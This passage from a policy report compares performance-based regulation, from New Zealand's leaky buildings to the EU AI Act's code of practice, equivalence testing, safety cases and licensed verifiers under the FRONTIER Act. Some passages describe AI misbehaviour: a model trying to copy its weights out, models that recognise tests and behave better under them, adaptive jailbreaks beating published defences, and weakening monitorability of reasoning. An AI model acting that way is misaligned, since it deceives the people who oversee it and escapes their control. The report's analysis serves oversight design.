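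From the mid-1990s, buyers wanted houses in a Mediterranean style, with balconies and no eaves, which also allowed a bigger house on a small plot. Builders fixed a continuous skin of fibre cement, stucco or plastered polystyrene over a timber frame. Four features turned small leaks into serious damage:

- Without eaves, wind-driven rain hit the walls directly.
- The skin kept water out only as long as every joint and seal was sound.
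- Many walls had no drainage cavity behind the skin, so water that got in could not get out.
- From 1995 the frame was often untreated timber, which rots quickly when wet.

Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, point out that the industry made these choices at different times and for different reasons. Each choice removed a defence that had helped older houses tolerate leaks. The change to untreated timber came from a revised national technical standard, so the failure wasn't confined to builders' own alternatives. An approver who compared a new cladding with a listed one might reasonably have found that it shed rain just as well, but missed that the older wall could survive a leak because its frame was treated.

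Unlike the FAA, New Zealand's approvers were making narrow comparisons while the rest of the design was also changing, and they often made even those comparisons badly. Mosley (2025), in *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies*, reports that councils granted consents on deficient documents, with too little detail on the flashings that seal joints around windows and roofs. Some buildings received compliance certificates before their inspections were finished. Feedback was also poor, because rot spreads behind the cladding for years before an owner notices. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* blames weak feedback from dozens of local authorities, each applying the law separately.

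The Building Today article defends the law by claiming that no leaky building complied with the code. That may well be true, since the code required walls to keep water out. But the approval process existed to stop buildings that didn't comply, so the argument only shifts the blame from the code to the people applying it.

### Peter May's diagnosis and the size of the bill

The political scientist Peter May wrote about the leaky buildings in 2003 and returned to building safety in *Regulatory regimes and accountability* (May 2007), a comparison that also covered food and nuclear power. An inspector can check whether a builder took the actions a law prescribes, but May found gaps in accountability at several levels when the law instead prescribes results or management systems. Those gaps can undermine safety and allow subtle forms of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve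 the industry it oversees.

New Zealand fits this description closely. An official inquiry led by Don Hunn, which Mosley quotes, heard that on many projects "no-one takes overall responsibility for the project anymore". Layton cites a later government review in which designers thought meeting the code was the builder's job, while builders thought it was the council's. Private certifiers had a further reason to be lenient, because a strict one could lose work to a competitor.

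The liability rules did little to correct this. Owners could sue everyone involved, and any party found liable could have to pay the full cost. Many building companies no longer existed by the time the rot showed, so councils paid much of it. From 2011 the government and participating councils each offered to pay a quarter of approved repair costs to eligible owners who agreed not to sue them.

Others found the damage too late to sue. Around 2000, a developer built 61 townhouses in Mount Albert, Auckland, which private inspectors checked on the council's behalf. Mosley reports that the extent of the defects emerged only in 2024, long after the ten-year limit on lawsuits had passed. A unit that might otherwise have sold for NZ$850,000 sold for about NZ$420,000. The same loss on all 61 units would total about NZ$26.2 million.

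The usual estimate of the national cost comes from the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. In 2009 it estimated that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes were affected. Using a consensus figure of 42,000 homes, it estimated that repairs would cost NZ$11.3 billion, or about NZ$270,000 per home. Mosley cites other experts who estimated the cost at NZ$23 billion for 89,000 homes.

Layton objects that the repair bill overstates the law's net cost. Some houses would have leaked under the old rules too, and NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 prices was NZ$5.6 billion in the prices of 1991, when Parliament passed the act. After discounting for the years before the repairs fell due and making other adjustments, he estimated the net cost at about NZ$1.4 billion. Zuccollo and Hensen report that a productivity gain of 1.8 per cent a year from the freer rules would have offset it.

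That is a fair correction to the headline figure, but nobody has shown that the gain occurred. Even a real gain would not excuse the approval system, since better checks might have kept most of the innovation and avoided much of the rot. The losses also fell on a few tens of thousands of households, while any gains were spread across the whole country.

New Zealand kept the route for alternatives. Mumford's *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* (2010) describes the regime that took over in 2004 as still performance-based but more conservative. Approvers now need accreditation, and by 2011 the country had 69 accredited councils and no private certifiers. The acceptable solution for walls also became much longer. It scores a design for features such as missing eaves and requires a drained cavity behind many claddings when the score is high. Builders can find more designs on the list, so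 approvers have fewer alternatives to judge.

### Three ways to comply with the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives developers of very capable general-purpose models three ways to show that they meet their safety duties, each giving a different degree of protection. They can follow a harmonised technical standard, adhere to a code of practice, or use their own means.

The first way comes from older European laws on products such as toys and machinery. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a technical standard. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, anyone who conforms to it is presumed under Article 40 to meet the requirements of the act that the standard covers. So a standard on record-keeping would create no presumption about the quality of training data. The presumption is generally understood to be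 rebuttable.

The standards are late. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write them for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until the standards were ready, up to a final deadline. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it moves the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules.

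Companies could have shown compliance with the act without a standard, so the act did not require them to wait for one. The EU postponed the duties anyway, which suggests that few companies and regulators wanted to work without a list.

The 2023 request did not cover general-purpose models, so frontier developers have had to rely on the second way, the code. Under Article 56, the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, must encourage and help with codes of practice, which were due by 2 May 2025. Independent experts finished the code in July, and the Commission and the member states' representatives judged it adequate in August. The Commission can also give a code general validity across the EU by a formal act. If no adequate code had been ready in time, the Commission could have written common rules itself.

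Under Article 55(2), a developer may "rely on" the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Relying on the code gives a developer less than the presumption of conformity that comes with meeting a standard. Under the code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The third way is for developers that neither adhere to an approved code nor comply with a harmonised standard. They must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The table compares this with the older schemes.

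| | Britain | Queensland | New Zealand, 1991 act | EU, most capable AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of following the list | HSE treats it as enough | Satisfies section 26A | Counted as compliance | Developer may rely on the code, but it isn't conclusive |
| What an alternative must meet | The duty in the act | The standard in the code | The results in the building code | The duties in the act |
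| Who decides, and when | A criminal court, afterwards | A criminal court, afterwards | A council or private certifier, before construction | The Commission, at any time after the duties apply |
| Who must prove it | The defendant | Not stated | The applicant | The developer |

### Who signed, and what the Commission can do

METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed the code's safety and security chapter. The Commission's list from August 2025 also included Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it is in the same position as a non-signatory for its transparency and copyright duties.

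Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. Meta's own *Frontier AI Framework*, a safety policy from February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control or harmful manipulation, which the code always includes. The alternative means of compliance that Meta has given the Commission don't appear to be public, and the act doesn't require them to be.

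The safety duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. METR's reference, updated the day after the Omnibus took effect, still gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Since then, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines. It is unconfirmed whether the Commission has used these powers against a named developer. Models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

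The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Meta, with revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, that would be about $6 billion. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the company made under a code, which gives signatories some protection even if they have broken the law.

### Whether the voluntary code is the real benchmark

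In guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, the Commission expects a developer that does not adhere to the code to explain how its measures ensure compliance. For example, the developer could provide a gap analysis that goes through the code measure by measure, records what the developer does instead, and explains why that is enough. The Commission adds that the developer may get more requests for information and for access to test its models, because the AI Office will understand less about how it complies.

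An alternative legally has to satisfy the act's own duties, not match the code, and the words "for instance" in the guidelines leave room for other kinds of explanation. If the code demands more than the act does, a developer can admit that it falls short of the code and argue that the law doesn't require it to do more. Only the EU's courts can settle that argument, and the guidelines do not bind them.

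In practice the code will probably be the benchmark for most purposes, because the act's duties are general. A developer must evaluate its models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". An official deciding whether a company's security is adequate will look for something to compare it with, and the code is the only document the Commission has assessed as adequate for this purpose. Most large developers follow it, so it also shows what is feasible.

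The burden of proof has the same effect. Because a developer outside the code has to demonstrate that its means are adequate, every unexplained gap counts against it. Section 17 of the British act explicitly imposes a similar burden, but only after the prosecution has proved a departure from the code in court. The EU guidelines call for the developer to list its own departures first.

The code is still voluntary. A developer that has unusual technology, or thinks a measure is useless, can take a different approach if it is willing to pay for the evidence and perhaps for a court case. Meta can afford both, but a smaller company would probably find it cheaper to sign.

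The burden of proof could also shift during a dispute. While the Commission is assessing a developer's alternative, doubt counts against the developer. If the Commission then fines the developer and the developer challenges the fine, the EU's courts may require the Commission to prove the infringement, as they do in competition cases. No court has decided this under the AI Act.

### Guarding the weights inside and outside the code

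The developer in Draft C wanted to replace the cap on outgoing data with monitoring software. Suppose that developer sells its model in the EU and has signed the code, and that the cap is one of the code's listed measures.

It would first have to define a security goal that names the attackers its measures must stop. At a minimum, these are outsiders who don't work for a state, and insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out. Draft B left the choice of attackers to a judge.

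The developer would then have to show that the software achieves the same objective as the cap. If the model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the cap is 10 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 200 days to take them all. The software might notice a slow leak within a week, but a thief who disguised the data well enough to fool it could take everything in an afternoon, so the software alone would probably not be enough. The developer would have a much better case if it also kept a looser cap of 100 gigabytes a day, which would still leave 20 days to discover a disguised theft. It would record the comparison and be ready to defend it to the AI Office, and would follow the list for the rest of its security.

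A developer outside the code could use the same software. It would have to show that its security as a whole is adequate, so its gap analysis would cover the cap and every other listed measure that it doesn't use. That is close to the task in Draft B. But unlike the signatory, the developer could argue that it needs no substitute for the cap. For example, it might store the weights only in special hardware that never releases them in readable form. The Commission would then have to judge the hardware, probably relying mainly on the developer's own test results.

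The difference would be clearest after a theft of model weights. The code requires a signatory to report the theft to the AI Office within five days, even if nobody has been hurt. The act requires every developer of such a model to report serious incidents, but its definition lists deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights, and does not mention the theft of weights. A developer that has not signed the code could argue that it need not report a theft until somebody caused harm with the stolen model. Meta's complaint that the code goes beyond the act has some merit here.

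## How quickly AI safety lists go out of date, and whether equivalence can be shown

The EU's code of practice is a useful benchmark only while its listed measures still work on the newest models. The usual objection to any list is that AI changes faster than legislators can amend it. Critics of equivalence tests usually argue that a developer may be unable to prove equivalence when the failures that matter are rare. There is now enough evidence to check both objections.

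### Nine safety practices and how precisely to write them

In 2023 the British government published a list of nine safety practices for frontier developers. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, asked how precisely a law should describe each one. They placed every requirement on a scale from a principle, or legal standard, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", to a rule that names a testing protocol.

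The method has two steps. The first is to set a limit on how specific the requirement should be. A legislator asks how well experts understand the risk, whether it is clear what conduct would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how far the companies' interests match the aim of the law. The second step is to decide whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should fill in the detail. That depends on who has the expertise, how often the text will need updating, whose interests match the aim, and whether the higher body can supervise the lower one.

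| Practice | How specific for now | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that add safeguards as a model's capabilities grow | Abstract | Experts disagree about which safeguards suit which capabilities |
| Model evaluations and red-teaming | Abstract, even in technical standards | No settled best practice, and developers know best how to draw out their own models' abilities |
| Reporting information about models | Specific | Governments know what to ask for, and companies have reasons to withhold it |
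| Security, including model weights | In the middle | Security experts can adapt existing methods, but attacks peculiar to AI are less well understood |
| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Specific for ordinary software faults, looser for faults in models | Software companies already run such schemes, but it is often unclear how to fix a model |
| Labels for AI-generated material | Fairly specific | Other fields have technical standards to borrow |
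| Research on AI risks | Abstract | Little agreement on priorities |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Abstract | The best techniques will probably change |
| Controls on training data | Abstract | Nobody knows the full range of risks in a dataset |

Schuett and colleagues call the method coarse and are unsure exactly where many of the practices belong. They generally advise starting with broad duties, having regulators and outside bodies closely watch how developers meet them, and adding specific rules as best practice emerges. They also advise urgently building up the regulators' staff. American nuclear regulation, by contrast, started with detailed rules and loosened them from the 1990s. But the early nuclear regulators knew more about the technology than industry did, because the military had developed it.

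California and New York have followed about half of this advice. Their acts let developers decide what goes in a framework and set exact deadlines for incident reports, both of which fit the table well. But neither act requires an official to decide whether a framework is good enough. Schuett and colleagues rely on close oversight to stop developers from interpreting broad duties in their own favour.

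### The seven assumptions in late 2026

The advice depends on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that a law with more rules might be better if any of these assumptions is wrong.

They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing, and that many safety practices are immature. Both assumptions still seem correct. The Hugging Face break-in began inside a test environment, before any public release. OpenAI now applies its strictest security safeguards to all work on its Astra models, and is keeping a significant number of projects paused until it can move them to environments that meet the new requirements. A statute that had copied OpenAI's earlier controls into a safe harbour would now protect a level of security that the company no longer accepts for its most capable models.

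Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, because they have the staff, the money and full access to the models. That is mostly true, but according to a footnote in the chapter, METR, a non-profit, first developed the policies in the table's first row. They also assume that developers' interests differ from the public's. They admit that they can't tell whether this favours rules or principles, since a company that would stretch a principle might also look for loopholes in a rule.

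The assumption that regulators lack both information and expertise is becoming less true of information, because the European Commission can now demand documents and test models. It is unclear how many of its staff have the expertise to use these powers well. The assumption that developers can live with legal uncertainty holds for a handful of very rich companies, but would fail for many of the smaller developers that the EU may have to regulate if hundreds of models pass its computing threshold.

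The remaining assumption, which matters most here, is that regulators find it much easier to judge a company's practices than to write detailed rules. New Zealand's building approvers and the FDA's reviews of hip implants give reason to doubt this. Whether it holds for AI depends on the evidence a developer can give the regulator.

### When a legal proxy stops tracking its purpose

Legislators often can't specify exactly what they want to control, so they use a proxy that is easier to measure. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, is named for what happens when a legal rule relies on a proxy that fails. The rule may then miss conduct it should cover, or cover conduct it shouldn't.

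American export controls on supercomputers failed in this way. They were meant to keep hostile states from using powerful computers to design weapons, and in 1991 they covered any computer that could exceed 195 million theoretical operations a second. Commercial machines soon caught up, and by the end of 2000 the government had raised the limit six times, to 85,000 million, an average of roughly one doubling a year. But by the late 1990s a buyer could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. Raising the limit couldn't solve that problem, yet this kind of limit stayed in force until 2006.

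A safe harbour can fail for the same reason. In 1992 Congress protected people who copied music at home, and in return made buyers of digital recorders pay a royalty. Congress expected digital tape to become the normal format, and the act excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that an early MP3 player fell outside the act because it took its music from a hard drive. The royalty scheme had become almost irrelevant less than seven years after the act passed.

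The threshold of 10²⁶ training operations in SB 53 is a proxy for dangerous capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slow rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations when SB 53 came into force in January 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ by January 2028, just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. At the fast rate, it would take about 2.8 × 10²², far below either threshold. These estimates are too far apart for a legislature to sensibly write an automatic adjustment into the act.

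Developers can also get more from a model without a larger training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how they can use more computing power when the model answers a question (inference) or transfer a large model's abilities to a smaller one. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold laws and found that none attaches a duty to inference. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning but not inference.

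A computing threshold can still be useful as a first filter. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of California's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out that a developer can estimate its training computing in advance, and that whoever runs the data centre may be able to check it. A developer learns how many people use a model only after release, which is too late to trigger duties about training. But they advise against using computing alone, and say officials need the power to replace the metric as well as the threshold's value. Under SB 53, California's technology department can only recommend that the legislature make changes. The EU AI Act is more flexible, since the Commission can also consider benchmark results or the number of business users, and a scientific panel can alert it to models the threshold misses.

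*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, reviewing the rule regularly and amending it quickly. Regulators can amend rules quickly, as the US Commerce Department did with its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China. It introduced the limits in October 2022, Nvidia redesigned its chips to fall just outside them, and the department restricted the new designs in October 2023. Even so, a frontier developer can release several models in a year. Regular reviews have a poorer record, and the article acknowledges that agencies often treat them as a formality.

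*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rapid technological change doesn't call for equally rapid lawmaking. Legislators who accepted this would write fewer lists and leave more to general law. That would avoid outdated lists, but courts would usually decide too late when the risk is catastrophic.

### Tests that went out of date

Tests of what models can do are the clearest recent examples of standards going out of date. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that human reviewers had checked for faults. In February 2026 it published an audit and stopped treating the benchmark as a useful measure of frontier models. Some models had been trained on some of the problems, and at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems audited had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI audited problems that models often failed, so the share in the whole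 set was probably lower. Even so, a law passed in late 2024 that relied on this benchmark would have needed amending within about 18 months.

METR measures the length of tasks that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. It updated its task suite in January 2026. In May, it estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours at that rate, but warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the suite had too few long tasks.

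Saturated tests are a particular problem for the EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule, which compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of a reference model. If both models score at the top of the scale, they will look equal even if the new one is far more capable. The rule's other conditions might reveal the difference, but an outdated test makes equivalence look easier to prove.

Methods of supervising models also go out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that reading a model's written reasoning had become a less reliable check, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

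The standard response when a test stops being useful is to replace it with a better one. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* calls this reactive, because developers' efforts to score well help make the next test less useful too. It recommends that oversight include a way to detect when its own measurements are getting worse. A statute could do this by giving each named test an expiry date, so that the regulator has to renew the test or choose another.

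Draft A's five measures for protecting weights would probably have lasted better. Companies encrypted files, logged access and hired outsiders to attack their systems long before language models existed. These measures remain useful even if a new kind of attack may make them insufficient. Schuett and colleagues similarly judge that a law can be fairly specific about security and reporting but not about evaluations. However, nobody appears to have measured how long AI safety practices last, and failures attract more attention than a logging rule that still works.

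### How many trials it takes to show equivalence

An equivalence test doesn't have to name a practice that may go out of date, but somebody has to show that the substitute is good enough. Drug companies have a similar task when they compare a new drug with an established one. They often use a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the new drug is worse than the established one by more than a set margin.

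Suppose filter A blocks requests for help with cyberattacks, and a developer wants to replace it with filter B. Testers make the same number of attempts to get past each filter and count how often each one fails. B passes if the results show with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is no more than *d* above A's.

Two kinds of mistake are possible. The testers might pass a filter that is too weak, so they limit the chance of this to 5 per cent for a filter that is worse by exactly *d*. They might also reject a filter that is just as good. They therefore make enough attempts to give such a filter an 80 per cent chance of passing, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. If both filters really fail at the same rate, *p*, the number of attempts needed on each is about

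6.18 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

The figure 6.18 comes from the two error rates. It is (1.645 + 0.842)², where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a normal curve that correspond to 5 per cent and 80 per cent.

| Failure rate, *p* | Margin, *d* | Attempts on each filter | Expected failures of each filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 percentage points | 4,900 | 49 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 points | 49,400 | 49 |
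| 0.01% | 0.005 points | 494,000 | 49 |

In the first row, if A failed 49 times in 4,900 attempts, B would pass with up to 56 failures. A computer could run even the last row on a filter quite cheaply. But if each attempt took a skilled human tester half an hour, testing both filters would take 4,900 hours for the first row, or about two and a half years of one person's work, and nearly 250 years for the last.

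The last column shows the bigger difficulty. As long as the margin is half the failure rate, the test needs about 50 failures of each safeguard, however rare failures are. Testers can produce 50 failures of a filter without hurting anyone, but they can't wait for 50 thefts of a frontier model's weights, let alone 50 incidents that each kill more than 50 people. For those harms they have to measure something else, such as staged attacks on a copy of the system, and assume that the results predict real failures.

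The words "at least as protective as" in Draft B allow no margin, and the number of attempts needed grows without limit as *d* approaches zero. A developer with the burden of proof could therefore never be confident of showing that an equally good safeguard met the test. It would need a better one. If safeguard B failed half as often as safeguard A, at 0.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent, about 3,700 attempts on each would give the developer an 80 per cent chance of proving that B was better. A legislature that wants to admit equally good substitutes should therefore state a margin. The EU code allows a "negligible margin of error" in benchmark scores but gives no number. Any margin also has to allow for a chain of comparisons, because each new model or safeguard can be worse than the last by the full margin.

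### Attackers who adapt and models that recognise a test

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that one attempt doesn't affect the next. This is reasonable for patients in a drug trial, but it poorly describes somebody trying to get past a filter, who learns from each failure and repeats whatever works.

Suppose two filters, A and B, each fail on 1 per cent of the test prompts. A's failures are scattered and hard to reproduce, while all of B's involve one unusual phrasing. The filters get the same score, but once an attacker finds the phrasing and shares it online, B stops almost nobody. Developers can fix a phrasing they know about, so the comparison also depends on how quickly they find it.

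Defences that do well on fixed tests can fail badly against determined attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and similar tricks. Most had originally been reported to have failure rates close to zero. By adapting their methods to each defence, the researchers got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Schuett and colleagues suggest that technical standards could require a certain level of robustness to jailbreaks. That requirement would mean little unless the standard also specified how hard testers had to try.

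A better measure might be the time or money a skilled team needs to break each safeguard. This takes into account what the team learns as it works, but it gives only one result per team. With five teams on each safeguard, ordinary differences in skill between teams could easily hide a real difference in protection.

Test results can also mislead because some recent models can tell when they are being tested and behave differently. Suppose that two models both misbehave in 1 per cent of real tasks but never when they recognise a test. The older model recognises half of its tests, so it misbehaves in 0.5 per cent of them. The newer one recognises 95 per cent, so it misbehaves in 0.05 per cent. The newer model looks ten times as safe, although both misbehave equally often in real use. Running 494,000 trials would make these estimates more precise without correcting the error. More realistic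 tests would help, as would comparing test results with records of each model's behaviour after release, but neither removes the problem for an unreleased model.

### What a trial with 153 people could settle

The best available experiment on whether chatbots help novices with dangerous biology shows how uncertain real results are. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks related to work with viruses, using either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Four people (5.2 per cent) in the group with models completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the other group.

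The researchers found no significant difference, but this doesn't show that the groups were equivalent. A simple calculation from these figures gives a 95 per cent interval for the models' effect on the success rate, from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 6, which would nearly double the rate. The researchers also combined results across tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with either a modest hindrance or a large increase in danger.

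Under the formula above, ruling out a rise of 2 percentage points from a rate of 6 per cent would take about 1,740 people in each group, about 23 times as many as took part. Even at its actual size, the trial needed weeks of supervised laboratory work. Evidence of equivalence can also go out of date as quickly as a list. The trial tested models from the middle of 2025, and developers had released stronger ones by the time the results appeared.

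### Safety cases as a substitute

Schuett and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a safety case before a developer deploys a new frontier system. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. It divides that claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. British regulators have long used safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

The developer guarding its weights might claim that theft is unlikely enough over the next year. It would then argue that outsiders can't reach the servers, that no employee acting alone can copy the weights, and that staff would notice a leak before a thief had the whole model. Logs, staged attacks and engineering analysis could support different parts of the argument, so no single test has to prove all of it. When a piece of evidence goes out of date, the regulator can see which claim fails.

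This structure can also support a claim about rare events without hundreds of thousands of trials. If three barriers each fail 1 per cent of the time, and the failures are unrelated, all three fail together once in a million attempts. But if one attempt in 1,000 comes from an administrator who switches off all three, the true rate is at least one in 1,000. The first estimate is then too low by a factor of at least 1,000, and testing each barrier separately would not reveal the mistake.

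*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument that a whole model is safe. A developer can argue that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument is the easiest to check, but it depends on capability tests and becomes harder to make as models improve. An argument from control may depend on monitoring, so the developer would have to revise it if the monitoring became less reliable.

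Safety cases have failed badly in other fields. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case, finished the year before the crash, was full of errors and had missed the danger. The people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. Accepting older models as references, as the EU code does, risks the same mistake.

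A safety case also differs from most equivalence tests because the developer argues that its system is safe enough, rather than as safe as something else. The regulator does not have to rely on a poor comparator, but it must decide how much risk is acceptable. It could ask for both kinds of argument, with the developer explaining where its safety case differs from one that the regulator has already accepted.

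A safety case is most convincing as a substitute for the statistical test when its main claims are narrow and outsiders can try to disprove them. For example, an outside team can spend a month testing the claim that no employee acting alone can copy the weights. The claim that a model would never help to cause a catastrophe is too broad to test this way. The reviewer has to look for a route to disaster that the developer left out, which takes about as much expertise as writing the case.

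## Leaving the judgment to licensed verifiers

AI companies employ many of the people with the expertise to review a safety case. Some American legislators have therefore proposed that government set the goal and license private bodies to judge whether each developer meets it. Their bills usually call these bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs).

### From regulatory markets to protection from lawsuits

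In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. Government would license several private regulators in each field. Every company would have to choose one but could switch, so the regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) quotes a passage in which they expected the regulators to invent new methods of supervision, some of them using AI.

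Dean Ball, then a fellow at the non-profit Fathom, proposed making the market voluntary and rewarding developers for joining. Under his proposal, a developer that joins has to meet technical standards published by its private regulator, which audits it once a year. In return, nobody can sue the developer in tort for harm that a customer causes by misusing its model. The protection doesn't apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also doesn't cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, so it would not have helped OpenAI in a suit over the Hugging Face break-in.

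Ball compares AI to the telephone network and the electricity grid. He thinks developers should be protected much as phone companies are, which can't be sued by victims of telephone fraud, because people can misuse intelligence in almost any way. He also worries that juries with no knowledge of AI would write the first rules. But unlike a phone company, a developer can train its product to refuse dangerous requests, and it can also watch for misuse. The comparison is closer for open-weight models, which users can run on their own computers, because the developer usually can't monitor them after release.

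A voluntary market could reward the most lenient regulator. Ball's answer is that if the state revokes a private regulator's licence, all of its clients lose their protection, including those that did nothing wrong. A careful developer would then have a reason to avoid a lax regulator. However, if one regulator had certified most of the industry, officials might hesitate to expose every large developer to lawsuits on the same day.

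Ball suggests that legislators could limit the full protection to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that threshold, the developer could have a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection. Incidents that cause more than $1 billion in damage, the amount in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, would then not qualify for the full protection.

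### The goal that the FRONTIER Act sets

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. The bill would require "very large" developers to hire an IVO licensed by a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A developer is "very large" if it has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years.

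The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits, but sees a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model will help somebody start an epidemic that kills 10 million people. That is an average of 1,000 deaths. If the IVO values each life at $10 million, the risk comes to $10 billion and the model passes. Another IVO looks at the same evidence and puts the chance at 1 in 2,000. The average is then 5,000 deaths and the risk is $50 billion, so the model fails. No test could show which estimate is right, for the reasons given in the previous section. The bill also doesn't specify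 how to value a life, over what period to count the benefits, or whether to count the developer's profits as benefits.

The test also depends only on the totals. Suppose a safeguard costing $100 million would halve the $10 billion risk. Under Learned Hand's formula, a developer that left it out would be negligent, because the safeguard costs far less than the $5 billion in expected harm it would prevent. But the model already passes the FRONTIER Act's test without the safeguard.

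### How a verifier gains and loses its licence

An applicant for a licence would submit a plan describing its tests and other methods, how it would get developers to fix problems, how it would keep its methods up to date, and the qualifications of its staff. The Under Secretary would then have to find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry, and that "every element" of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach the acceptable level. The second finding would require officials to judge in advance whether the applicant's methods will work. Expert panels could advise them, but part of the reason for licensing private bodies was that government lacks this expertise.

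The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence on any of these findings:

- The plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
- A change compromises its independence from the industry.
- Models it verified fail to reach the acceptable level.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has broken its other duties under the bill.

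An IVO can keep its licence after models it verified fail if it shows that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the models failed because the developer didn't make the fix. This rewards an IVO for giving warnings, although a nervous one might recommend every precaution it can think of. The finding on obsolete methods addresses outdated tests, but only if somebody notices in time that they are outdated.

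An IVO would report to the developer and the government simultaneously at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO another seven to give an opinion on whether it was adequate. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could restrict or suspend the model for up to 45 days under a provisional order, then for renewable periods of 90 days.

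The government's powers are weaker when a danger is serious but not imminent. A developer could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, or failing to publish its reports. The bill does not list a penalty for missing the acceptable level or ignoring a recommended fix. It tells the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might resolve this omission. If they don't, a developer could publish a damning assessment without fixing the problems it identifies. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix shortcomings early.

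### Judging a framework and checking compliance with it

The FRONTIER Act also requires a yearly compliance audit, which checks only whether a developer follows its own framework. The requirement applies to "large" developers and above, with "large" meaning more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The auditor must be competent and have no financial interest in the developer, but doesn't need a licence. A very large developer needs both an audit and an IVO.

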